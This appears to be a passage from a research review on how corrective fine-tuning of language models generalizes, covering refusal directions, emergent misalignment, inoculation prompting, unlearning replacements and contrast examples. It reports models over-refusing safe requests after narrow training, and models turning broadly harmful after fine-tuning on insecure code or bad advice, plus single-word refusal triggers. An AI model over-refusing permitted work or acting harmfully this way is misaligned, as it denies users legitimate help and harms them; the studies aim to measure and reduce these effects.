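Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. The model can't answer if the person doesn't exist, and it shouldn't answer if the number is private. The other two prompts in each set were versions it could properly answer. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They subtracted the average for the answerable prompts from the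 average for the refused ones to get a **refusal direction**, which describes how the model's internal state differs when it is about to refuse.

In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. These figures come from the layer with the closest match in each model, so the similarity was no higher at other layers.

A simple classifier trained to recognize unsafe requests also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a classifier trained on unanswerable questions reached only 58% to 63% on unsafe requests, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first determines that it will refuse and determines the reason only in its last layers. They didn't test whether training on one kind of refusal increases the other, but they found that the order of training matters. Models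 that learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly, while models trained in the reverse order largely avoided these losses.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests that treat the model as human. Their directions were less alike than Son and colleagues', with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, perhaps partly because the prompts were less closely matched. Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the activations of Gemma, one of the three models tested, had almost the same effect. Gemma then refused at least 92% of the prompts it should have refused and at least 93% of those it should have answered, up from half of each group. The researchers had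 chosen the prompts to produce that 50% starting rate.

Changing the direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. For instance, the direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it wasn't one. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features. They found that all 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, while other features were specific to particular styles or subjects.

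These results make it plausible that a correction could raise refusals everywhere, but they don't show by how much. At the strengths reported, the model refused nearly everything, so differences between the 11 directions would be hard to see. Adding a direction by hand is also a much cruder change than training on a few questions about one mayor.

If a correction did strengthen the shared part, the damage would depend on how close the model already was to refusing each question. Suppose training adds 2.3 to the log-odds of refusing every question, as one shared feature did in the earlier example. A request that the model refused 20% of the time would be refused 71% of the time, while refusals of an ordinary question would rise only from 0.01% to 0.1%. The requests most at risk would be safe ones that sound dangerous, whether or not they had anything to do with Reyes. XSTest and OR-Bench contain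 such requests, so they would be useful for measuring this damage.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change far more than the answers it targets. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". They called this **emergent misalignment**. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. Tan and colleagues produced it with harmless answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

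Researchers disagree about the cause. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several proposals. One is that the model has learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and the bad examples make it act like a worse one. Another is that training releases harmful abilities that earlier safety training had suppressed. Soligo and colleagues argue that behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly in only one area.

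Zhang and colleagues' own experiments give Soligo's view some support. They trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. None produced a model that learned the advice as well as the others but behaved much better elsewhere. On the larger sets of test questions, the differences were only about two to five points out of 100. If general solutions are easier to learn, a model might also learn "refuse questions about Reyes" more easily than "refuse to discuss whether Reyes went to jail for bribery", because the broader rule requires fewer distinctions.

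Even so, emergent misalignment is still partly related to similarity. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after training, on both the training prompts and unrelated test prompts. Training shifted both sets of activations in similar directions, and the shifts matched more closely for test prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched, compared with about 3% when the researchers used random directions as a control. But in the last layer it accounted for only 26%, and the comparisons cover just three combinations of model and data, all using Qwen models. They also measure changes inside the model, not how badly it behaved.

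Two prompts that look unrelated to a person can have similar representations inside the model. A developer should measure how similar those representations are before concluding that a correction has spread beyond similar questions.

### A constant shift on unrelated text

Some of the changes that narrow training makes to a model's activations are present whatever text the model processes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly trained models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This average difference reflected the content of the training, even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

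When the researchers added more of that difference to the activations, the models wrote text resembling their training data. One model that had learned false facts about baking cakes wrote something like a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent that could see such results and ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

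Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict them all a little better by always leaning towards cakes. Consistent with this, removing the shift made three models worse at predicting their training documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The third had changed so much that the test was hard to interpret. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot caused little or no shift, and mixing unrelated text into narrow training greatly reduced the shift.

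A correction that contains only refusals about Reyes is narrow in this way. The model could fit all of it slightly better by becoming a little more likely to refuse, or to mention bribery, whatever the prompt. In the four-feature model, the question form Q has the same effect because it is present in every question. But Minder and colleagues' experiments on mixing used 40,000 training documents for each set of false facts, far more than one claim would need. They also found that fewer documents left a weaker trace.

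A constant shift also doesn't always affect what the model does. In *The Illusion of Expertise*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a shift in models that read both images and text, after the models were trained on medicine, food or satellite images. The shift was about as strong with a blank image or random noise as with a real picture. Training on medical material had cut one model's accuracy on a general test from 55% to 35%. Subtracting part of the shift while the model ran raised accuracy to 46%, recovering 54% of the loss, but subtracting twice as much reduced it to 3%. The same treatment recovered 46% of the loss in a second family of models but only 2% in a third, although the third also had the shift. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the different way the third family combines images with text.

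### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues' main proposal is **inoculation prompting**, a way to stop an unwanted trait from generalizing. The developer adds an instruction asking for the trait to the training examples, then removes the instruction after training. For example, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

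The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced harmful answers to other questions in all three cases that Tan and colleagues tried, and the models still learned the narrow task. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it did not have this effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish already assigns a high probability to a Spanish answer, so there is less error to correct and training changes its general behavior less. This fits the learning-dynamics equation, in which every change is proportional to the error. It also resembles Sun and colleagues' finding that a keyword appeared less often in unrelated answers when the training text led up to it gradually.

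Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite a report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when a developer used it in production training. They also list several drawbacks:

- It works poorly if an instruction can't bring out the unwanted trait in the first place.
- It can suppress traits the developer wants. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals.
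- The trait may become conditional instead of disappearing. A later instruction that shares keywords with the original one, or even contradicts it, can bring the trait back.

Riché and colleagues' alternative is an **inoculation adapter**, a small set of extra parameters trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, keep it fixed during the main training and then discard it. This worked on traits that instructions couldn't bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't know. The simplest version left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting. But it retained less of the wanted behavior, and the average results over nine experiments are too uncertain to show how much better adapters are.

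### Could inoculation narrow one correction?

For Reyes, a developer might add "You refuse every question about Anna Reyes" to the training examples and remove it afterwards. Unlike Spanish and capital letters, which are separate habits, refusing the target question is part of refusing every question about Reyes, so this instruction would also produce the refusal the developer wants. That would leave the model almost no error to learn from, and it might return to the false claim once the instruction was gone.

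The method seems more promising when the replacement answer states the true fact. An instruction such as "You deny every accusation against a politician" would explain the "No", but the model would still have to learn that Reyes reported the scheme. It is uncertain whether the model would learn the denial well enough to keep using it.

One of Tan and colleagues' experiments suggests that an instruction can draw on quite specific associations that a model has learned. They first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated about as well as a direct mention of Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct mention of capitals. The results were inconsistent, and the experiment was quite different from correcting a single fact.

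The possible triggers would be a particular problem for Reyes. If her town runs a chatbot whose instructions name her, those instructions could bring back the refusals that the inoculation was supposed to prevent. Near contrasts seem a more direct way to keep the correction narrow, because they show the model which questions about Reyes to keep answering. Inoculation may be better for preventing a general rise in refusals.

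### Which observations would tell them apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts after a correction that uses refusals and no contrast examples. "Unchanged" means about the same number of refusals or warnings as before training.

| Test | Plain similarity | Rule about Reyes | Shared refusal machinery | Change in general disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Reyes that don't name her or the accusation | Few refusals | As many refusals as when she is named | Few refusals | Few refusals |
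| Did Victor Hale go to jail for bribery? | Many refusals | Unchanged | Few refusals | Few refusals |
| Safe requests on other subjects that sound dangerous | Few refusals | Unchanged | Many more refusals | Some more refusals |
| Warnings and evasive answers on ordinary subjects | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | More than before |

Real results could easily fit more than one column, since a model could learn a rule about Reyes and also become more cautious in general. Training a second copy of the model with a denial in place of the refusal would help tell these effects apart. If shared refusal machinery caused the extra refusals of safe requests, they should disappear in the second copy. If the model had learned a rule about Reyes, the second copy could still learn it and give wrong denials about her where the first copy refused.

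A developer with access to the model's activations can also test for a constant shift directly, by measuring the average difference in activations on unrelated text and subtracting part of it while the model answers. If the model then stops refusing ordinary questions but still refuses the target question, the shift probably caused the extra refusals. If nothing improves, the shift may be harmless, as it seems to have been in the third of Zeng and colleagues' model families. The test also needs a control that subtracts a shift of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can change how often a model refuses.

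## Choosing what the model should say instead

A developer can diagnose a fault by training one copy of a model to refuse to answer and another to deny the claim, but users will get only one of them. The choice of replacement answer affects more than the target question, as Dolgova and Stich found with images.

The table lists five possible answers to "Did Anna Reyes go to jail for bribery?"

| Replacement answer | Example | What the model might wrongly learn |
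|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | I can't discuss that. | To refuse any question about Reyes or bribery |
| "I don't know" | I don't know. | To claim ignorance of other facts about Reyes |
| Bare denial | No, she did not. | To deny true things about Reyes, or crimes that other people did commit |
| Invented alternative | She went to jail for tax fraud. | To make up facts about Reyes and others |
| True fact with a reason | Anna Reyes reported the bribery. Two managers went to jail for it. | To credit other people with reporting crimes |

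The last column is partly guesswork. There are relevant experiments for the first four rows, but none of them involved correcting one false claim about one person.

### Refusing without a refusal statement

Refusals in training data usually have two parts, a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part causes false refusals. They had a language model rewrite the refusals to 256 harmful requests in several ways, changing as little else as possible. They trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters on each version, along with the same 1,024 ordinary examples.

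The test consisted of safe requests that sound dangerous, from XSTest and a similar set, OKTest. An answer that withheld what the user wanted counted as a refusal, even if it looked helpful. The table gives the share of these requests that each model refused.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 60% | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| Statement only | 54% | 45% | 46% | 58% |
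| Reason only | 35% | 24% | 32% | 29% |
| Reason that names the request | 25% | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Reason in general terms | 37% | 25% | 42% | 33% |

Leaving out the statement removed between 38% and 50% of the false refusals, and the models could still refuse harmful requests. When a user asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained only on reasons answered that this was illegal and dangerous, but it gave instructions when the user asked about a balloon. Safety fell slightly. On two sets of harmful requests, models trained on the statement and reason complied with at most 3% of either set, compared with up to 6% for models trained on reasons alone and up to 8% for those trained on reasons that named the request.

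Reasons are longer than statements, so Kim and Kim also trained models on only the first sentence of each reason, which is about as long as a statement. These models still refused far fewer safe requests than those trained on statements. Moving the statement from the start of the answer to the end also lowered Llama's false refusals, from 60% to 44%.

A fixed opening of any kind, even one that doesn't refuse, seems to cause much of the increase in false refusals. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama's false refusals rose from 35% to 55%. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one lowered the rate from 60% to 45%, which is still higher than with no statement.

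The four-feature model suggests why. If the answer to every harmful request opens with the same words, a language model can learn to produce them from whatever those requests have in common, such as alarming vocabulary. To produce a reason that mentions counterfeiting, it has to use the subject of that particular request. Kim and Kim give a similar explanation. They checked it by blanking out one word of a safe request at a time to see which words most affected the first token of Llama's answer. After reading about 150 requests, they judged that the words with the most effect were meaningful ones in at least 97% of cases after training on reasons alone, but in only 9% to 14% after training on the statement and reason.

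### When one word triggers the refusal

Reyes's name could become a trigger for refusals, much as an unusual string triggered harmful answers in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Kim tested whether five ordinary words could trigger refusals. They started with the reason-only data and added a refusal statement only to the examples whose request contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. They then asked Llama 50 safe questions for each word. The table shows how many it answered properly.

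| Word in the safe question | No refusal statements in training | Statements attached to this word | Statements attached to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

The model did worst on questions about each word when the refusal statements were attached to that word. But answers to questions about "money" dropped to 42% whichever word the statements were attached to, so only the last six points of that fall, or three questions out of 50, are specific to "money". The effect for "kill" is about as small. The consistent direction across all five words is better evidence than any single row.

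The effect might well be stronger for "Reyes" than for "shoot", since ordinary training data contain plenty of harmless uses of "shoot" but probably very few mentions of a small-town mayor. Including a reason in the refusal would help, but the natural reason not to say that Reyes went to jail is that she didn't. If the model gives only that reason, it is stating the true fact rather than refusing.

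### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

"I don't know" sounds more honest than a refusal, and researchers have trained models to say it for years. In *R-Tuning*, an early method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and sorted the questions by whether its answer was right. They kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A variant replaced the answer entirely with an expression of uncertainty.

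The training usually made the models' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. On exam subjects outside the training data, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.4 at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. A three-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit also appeared on a dataset the models had not trained on, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusing is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. That is useful for a model that guesses too much, but if a developer wants to change only one answer about Reyes, the model may learn to refuse other questions too.

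The variant that replaces answers can make models refuse questions they could otherwise answer. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that it lowered accuracy on the trivia dataset TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. They identify two causes.

The first, **static conflict**, occurs when two questions have nearly the same internal representation in the model but opposite labels. One is labelled with its ordinary answer because the model happened to get it right, and the other is labelled "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues often found such pairs, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 between their representations.

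**Dynamic conflict** occurs when a model becomes able to answer a question during training, but the training data still give "I don't know" as the answer. To measure this, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B only on MMLU exam questions that it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%. This probably overstates the problem, since even tiny rises counted. In the same test on TriviaQA, the probability rose for only about 12% to 23% of such questions.

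Their remedy was to drop the questions on which the model was improving, and to use "I don't know" only where its answers were least certain. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, this cut wrong answers from 21.6% to 9.6%, but it also cut right answers from 63.9% to 53.3%. The model was refusing more questions, not fewer. The remedy still counts as an improvement on the score that Zhu and colleagues designed, which simplifies to

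$$\text{Score}=P_c-P_w\,\frac{P_{c,0}}{P_{w,0}}$$

Here *P*_c and *P*_w are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and the subscript 0 marks the same percentages before training. The original model gave 66.8% right answers and 33.1% wrong ones, so avoiding one wrong answer offsets losing about two right ones. That may be a fair exchange for a general assistant, but it is a poor one for a correction that is supposed to leave other answers unchanged.

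Both conflicts could arise with Reyes. "Did Anna Reyes go to jail for bribery?" would get "I don't know", while the similar question "Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?" would get "Yes". This static conflict is milder than the one in the trivia data, because the wording of these questions shows which answer each should get, whereas the wording of a trivia question doesn't show whether a particular model can answer it. The dynamic conflict may be harder to avoid. As the model learns from the second example that Reyes reported the scheme, it gains evidence that she wasn't convicted over it, but it is still trained to answer "I don't know" to the first question.

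### The cost of invented answers

In unlearning, the developer wants to remove something true, so there may be no true replacement to offer. Some methods therefore train the model on an invented one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared these methods with refusals and with methods that only make the old text less probable. The task was to make two models forget well-known people. They measured the damage by a ratio called retain cost:

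$$C_r=\frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

Δ_f is the fall in accuracy on what the model should forget, and Δ_r is the fall on what it should keep. A cost of 1 means that the two falls are equal.

| What training does | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the old text less probable (two methods) | 0.28–0.33 | 0.45–0.51 |
| Teaches a refusal (two methods) | 0.44–0.54 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Teaches invented facts (three methods) | 0.61–1.30 | 0.71–1.60 |

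Ye and colleagues suspected that the invented facts were contradicting one another. When a program invents each training example separately, one may say Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. Other conflicts are harder to spot, such as an invented father and grandfather who couldn't belong to the same family. The researchers compared the parameter changes that training on different passages about the same person would produce. These changes were in opposing directions for nearly half of the pairs of passages with invented facts, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages.

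They then wrote one consistent false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it and discarded any that departed from it. The opposing pairs almost disappeared. Accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 48.8% with the conflicting passages to 37.6%, but accuracy on what the model should have kept hardly changed, from 57.2% to 56.6%. Contradictions therefore seem to explain the weak forgetting better than the damage elsewhere. If both versions started from the accuracies reported for the original model, about 92% on each set, the retain cost fell from 0.80 to 0.65, which is still higher than for either refusal method on the same model.

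The model forgot no more when 90% of the passages were consistent than when none were, so even a few contradictions removed the benefit of consistency.

The other drawback is that a model trained on false statements may invent things on other subjects. On HaluEval, a test for made-up content, Llama's score fell from 70.8% to between 38% and 45% with the three methods that teach invented facts. The refusal methods raised its score, apparently because models that refuse too much do better on this test. The results for Mistral were less clear. Two of the invented-fact methods lowered its score by 25 and 48 points, but the third lowered it by 11, about the same as one of the refusal methods.

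An invented alternative makes little sense for Reyes, because it could accuse her of something else and the developer already has a true answer. But corrections that are meant to be true can contradict one another too. If a language model writes 50 versions of the answer, some may say that Reyes went to the police and others that she told an auditor. A sensible precaution is to write down the facts once and check every training answer against them.

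### Contradicting the claim

A bare denial is true in Reyes's case, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used similar statements for unlearning in *LUNE*. They trained models on statements that contradict a fact, such as "The capital of France is not Paris", or replace it with a false one, such as that the capital is Lyon. The training changed only a small set of added parameters and used no ordinary examples. On four benchmarks, the models stopped giving the unwanted fact for 88.5% to 91.8% of prompts and kept about 94% to 96% of their performance on unrelated tasks.

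On one of the benchmarks, the researchers also varied how clearly the training statements opposed the fact.

| Training statement | Unwanted fact gone | Gone when reworded | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ("The capital of France is Lyon") | 88.5% | 79.4% | 93.7% |
| Hedged ("Paris may not always be considered France's capital") | 78.0% | 67.2% | 91.0% |
| Irrelevant ("France has many important cities") | 65.3% | 53.9% | 89.4% |

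The hedge worked less well than "No" and did slightly more damage to the rest of the model, which is some reason to prefer "No" to a vague answer about Reyes. The last row also shows how lenient the test is. A sentence about French cities can't teach anyone that Paris isn't the capital, but any answer that left out the unwanted fact counted as a success, even an evasive one.

Liu and colleagues did not compare plain negations with invented alternatives, so the results can't show which is better. Tests on unrelated tasks also can't show whether the denials spread to other facts about Paris.

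The wording of a denial may also affect how far it spreads to other questions. "No, Anna Reyes did not go to jail for bribery" states the claim being denied, so it may spread less than "No, she did not." But both begin with "No", and Lu and colleagues' analysis of refusals suggests that the first token may largely determine what follows. Beginning with the fact may be safer still, as in "Anna Reyes reported the bribery and never faced charges."

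### The true fact, and what to do without one

An answer that gives the true fact with a reason looks like the best choice for Reyes. It resembles the answers that caused the fewest false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments, and it avoids training the model to state falsehoods or claim ignorance. The evidence is indirect, however, because none of these studies trained a model on true corrections.

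A longer answer also contains more words that could spread to answers about other things. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a surprising word from one training text did this. Here the phrase "reported the bribery" might turn up in answers about Lena Ortiz, the mayor with a clean record, who had nothing to do with the case. The test questions about her should include some that would reveal this error, such as "What is Lena Ortiz known for?"

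Sometimes the developer can't find out whether a claim is true, because a user may complain about an accusation that no public record confirms or refutes. The model then needs to decline, but it can limit this to the accusation. For example, it can say "I have no reliable evidence that Anna Reyes went to jail for bribery" without implying that everything else about her is unknown or forbidden. The training examples should word this in several ways so that the model doesn't learn a fixed opening.

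### Would a separate answer for each claim help?

A developer with many claims to correct must also decide whether to use one stock refusal for all of them or a specific answer for each. Research on animals suggests that specific answers may have an advantage.

In 1970, Milton Trapold trained rats to press one lever when they heard a clicker and another when they heard a tone. Rats that got food for one correct choice and sugar for the other learned faster than rats whose rewards did not depend on the sound. Psychologists call this the **differential outcomes effect** and have since found it in many species. Trapold and his colleagues later found it in pigeons even when one correct choice brought a reward and the other brought nothing.

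The usual explanation is that the animal learns to expect a particular reward when it hears a particular sound, and this expectation works as a second cue. A rat that expects sugar presses the sugar lever even if it is unsure which sound it heard. Another possibility is that different outcomes make the sounds themselves easier to tell apart. Learning can sharpen perception in people. In *Associative learning shapes visual discrimination in a web-based classical conditioning task*, volunteers became better at judging whether two orientations were identical after differential training, but not after training that encouraged them to generalize. However, that experiment did not compare different rewards with a single reward.

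The effect doesn't always appear. In *Learning and Recall of Medical Treatment-Related Information in Older Adults*, separate outcomes helped older adults learn but not younger ones. The task may have been too easy for the younger adults to need the help, since accuracy across all participants reached 95% by the end.

Specific corrections might benefit a language model for the same reason, but this is only a conjecture. The rats received a reward separate from their response, whereas in fine-tuning the answer is the response and there is no separate reward to expect. If specific answers instead help by making the questions easier to tell apart, the model's internal representations of those questions should become less alike during training. Lu and colleagues saw almost no such change when they trained models to refuse, but they did not compare one stock refusal with many specific answers.

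Kim and Kim's results fit the conjecture only in part. As the conjecture predicts, reasons that named the request caused fewer false refusals than general ones. But using 15 different refusal statements also helped, although nothing in Kim and Kim's description suggests that each wording was paired with a particular kind of request. In animal experiments, varying rewards at random doesn't usually help in this way. Variety may help a model simply by preventing it from learning one fixed opening.

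A developer could test these explanations by correcting 50 false claims in three copies of a model. The first copy would learn one refusal for all 50 claims. The second would learn a differently worded refusal for each claim and use it for every paraphrase of that claim. The third would learn the same 50 refusals, but shuffled so that paraphrases of the same claim got different wordings. None of the refusals would state the true facts or name the claim, so the copies would differ only in how the refusals matched the questions. If the second copy gave fewer false refusals than the third, that would be evidence of something like the differential outcomes effect. If the second and third gave equally few, and both gave fewer than the first, varied wording alone would be enough to reduce false refusals.

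## Choosing the contrast examples

Corrective training also has to show the model where the replacement answer doesn't belong. In the conditioning experiments, contrasting a tone with silence was enough to make pigeons' responses peak clearly around that tone, and contrasting it with a nearby tone made the peak sharper. A question can resemble the target question in more ways than one tone can resemble another, because it may share the person, the accusation or only the grammar. The four-feature model gives a first idea of which contrasts a correction needs.

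### What each contrast removes

In that model, training on the target question alone gave the person (P), the accusation words (C), the question form (Q) and the exact proposition (X) a weight of 1/4 each. Each contrast example adds the condition that the weights of its features must sum to zero for the model to answer it. Features that always appear together still receive the same changes, so they end with equal weights.

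Suppose the developer adds a generic contrast, "What is the boiling point of water?", which has only the feature Q. P, C and X appear only in the target question, so

$$w_Q=0,\qquad w_P=w_C=w_X,\qquad w_P+w_C+w_Q+w_X=1$$

and P, C and X each end at 1/3. The model still refuses to name Reyes's office with strength 1/3 (P + Q), and the question about Victor Hale also gets 1/3 (C + Q).

Now the developer adds questions on other facts about Reyes, such as her office. These questions have P and Q, so P must also fall to zero. C and X are still equal and must sum to 1, so each is 1/2. The model names Reyes's office again, but its refusal of the question about Hale has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Because Reyes's name no longer predicts the refusal, the accusation words account for more of it.

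Finally, suppose the only contrast is "Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?", which has P, C and Q. Those three features now always appear together, so their weights are equal. These weights must also sum to zero, so each is zero and X has the whole weight of 1.

| Contrast examples | Reyes's office | Hale and jail | Did Reyes report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Generic | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
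| Generic and other facts about Reyes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Same words, different proposition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is too good to be true, because it assumes that the contrast has no feature of its own. The word "report" doesn't occur in the target question, so the model could learn to answer whenever it sees "report" and go on refusing other questions about Reyes and bribery. Suppose there are *n* contrasts of this kind, each with one distinctive feature, and the three shared features each end with weight *s*. Each distinctive feature then needs a weight of −3*s* to cancel them. A shared feature gains whatever X gains from the target question and loses whatever the distinctive features lose, so

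$$s=w_X-3ns,\qquad 3s+w_X=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\frac{1}{4+3n}$$

A new question with the same words gets a refusal strength of 3*s*, which is 43% after one contrast, 16% after five and 9% after ten. So it seems better to write ten contrasts about different facts than to reword one ten times.

In the model, looser contrasts could also be enough, but only if nothing responds to the combination of Reyes and bribery. In that case, a generic contrast, one about Reyes's office and one about Hale would together bring P, C and Q to zero. If something does respond to the combination, it appears only in questions that mention both, and it would share the refusal equally with X. The question about whether Reyes reported the scheme would then still get 1/2.

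### Matched contrasts and generic ones

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for refusals of harmful requests. The researchers asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each harmless version at three levels. Level 1 changed only the wording, level 2 could drop one detail, and level 3 could drop any number of details.

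They then trained a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been removed and measured how often it refused the harmless versions, which amounts to measuring a generalization gradient.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
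| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained only on refusals has an almost flat gradient, like the pigeons that heard the tone continuously. It refuses at nearly the same rate however far the questions are from its training data. When the training data also includes ordinary requests, apparently generic ones, refusals fall from 71% to 45% as the questions become less similar to the training data. Even the 45% is far above the refusal rate before training.

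Next, Xue and colleagues used the harmless versions as contrast examples. They compared 248 of these matched contrasts with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The table covers four combinations of model and training method. Each cell gives the rate before training, then after training with generic contrasts, then after training with matched ones.

| Model and training | Maths problems refused (GSM-8k) | Harmless but alarming requests refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) |
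|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning | 0 / 95.75 / 0.99% | 17 / 100 / 59% | 86 / 1 / 8% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary fine-tuning | 0 / 30 / 0% | 10 / 100 / 52% | 91 / 0.5 / 5% |
| Llama 2, refusals that follow a compliant opening | 0.2 / 51 / 1% | 5 / 100 / 55% | 48 / 18 / 25% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 0 / 0 / 0% | 17 / 98 / 57% | 86 / 8 / 25% |

The matched contrasts did better on harmless requests in nearly every case, with about a ninetieth as many examples, but they also led to more compliance with harmful requests. For Reyes, the equivalent drawback would be a model that sometimes repeats the target claim.

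The maths result is the most striking and probably the least typical. Surprisingly, a model trained with 22,000 ordinary examples still refused 96% of school maths problems. Lu and colleagues drew on the same Alpaca set, and their smallest model stayed much less likely to refuse an ordinary request. The difference may come from the weight given to the refusals or from the choice of models. With reinforcement learning, the generic contrasts caused no refusals of maths. The OR-Bench column is better evidence because the generic contrasts failed in all four cases, while the matched ones removed 40% to 50% of the refusals.

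Xue and colleagues' results don't support their claim that, with ordinary fine-tuning, their data brought refusals below the level before training. On Koala, a set of everyday requests, Llama 3 refused 5% before training and 21% after training with matched contrasts. Refusals didn't fall below the starting level in any of the other tests of ordinary fine-tuning either. They also scored answers by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless answer without such a phrase counted as a proper answer to a harmless request or as harmful compliance with a harmful one.

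The matched and generic sets differed in more than closeness, so a further test by Xue and colleagues is useful. They built contrast sets from the level 2 and level 3 rewrites. On Koala, refusals rose from 21% with the original matched contrasts to 55% with level 2 and 60% with level 3, about the same as the 57% with Alpaca. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 8% to about 4%. Dropping one detail undid nearly all the benefit, which is surprising because the model had refused level 2 questions almost as often as the originals. If the result holds up, a contrast has to be very close to the training question to help much.

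### Contrasts within one topic

Refusing harmful requests in general is a much broader task than correcting one claim. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) came closer to the narrower task by separating requests within a single topic. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same political subjects.

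Training on political refusals without contrast examples raised refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest from 2% to 74%, although XSTest isn't about political persuasion. López-Ávila and colleagues then turned harmful training requests into pairs on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to a training set with some 32,000 refusals changed the results on new pairs as follows.

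| | Without harmless halves | With harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The training reduced wanted refusals by about four points and unwanted ones by nearly 29. Each side had 1,539 test questions from an earlier version of the question generator, and nobody had fully checked them for near-duplicates of the training questions. The result covers one topic and mainly one model.

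Other kinds of contrast examples corrected other errors. Harmless requests with alarming wording mainly reduced refusals of alarmingly worded requests, and the harmless halves mainly reduced refusals of political questions. The four-feature model roughly predicts this, since a contrast example lowers the weights of only the features it contains.

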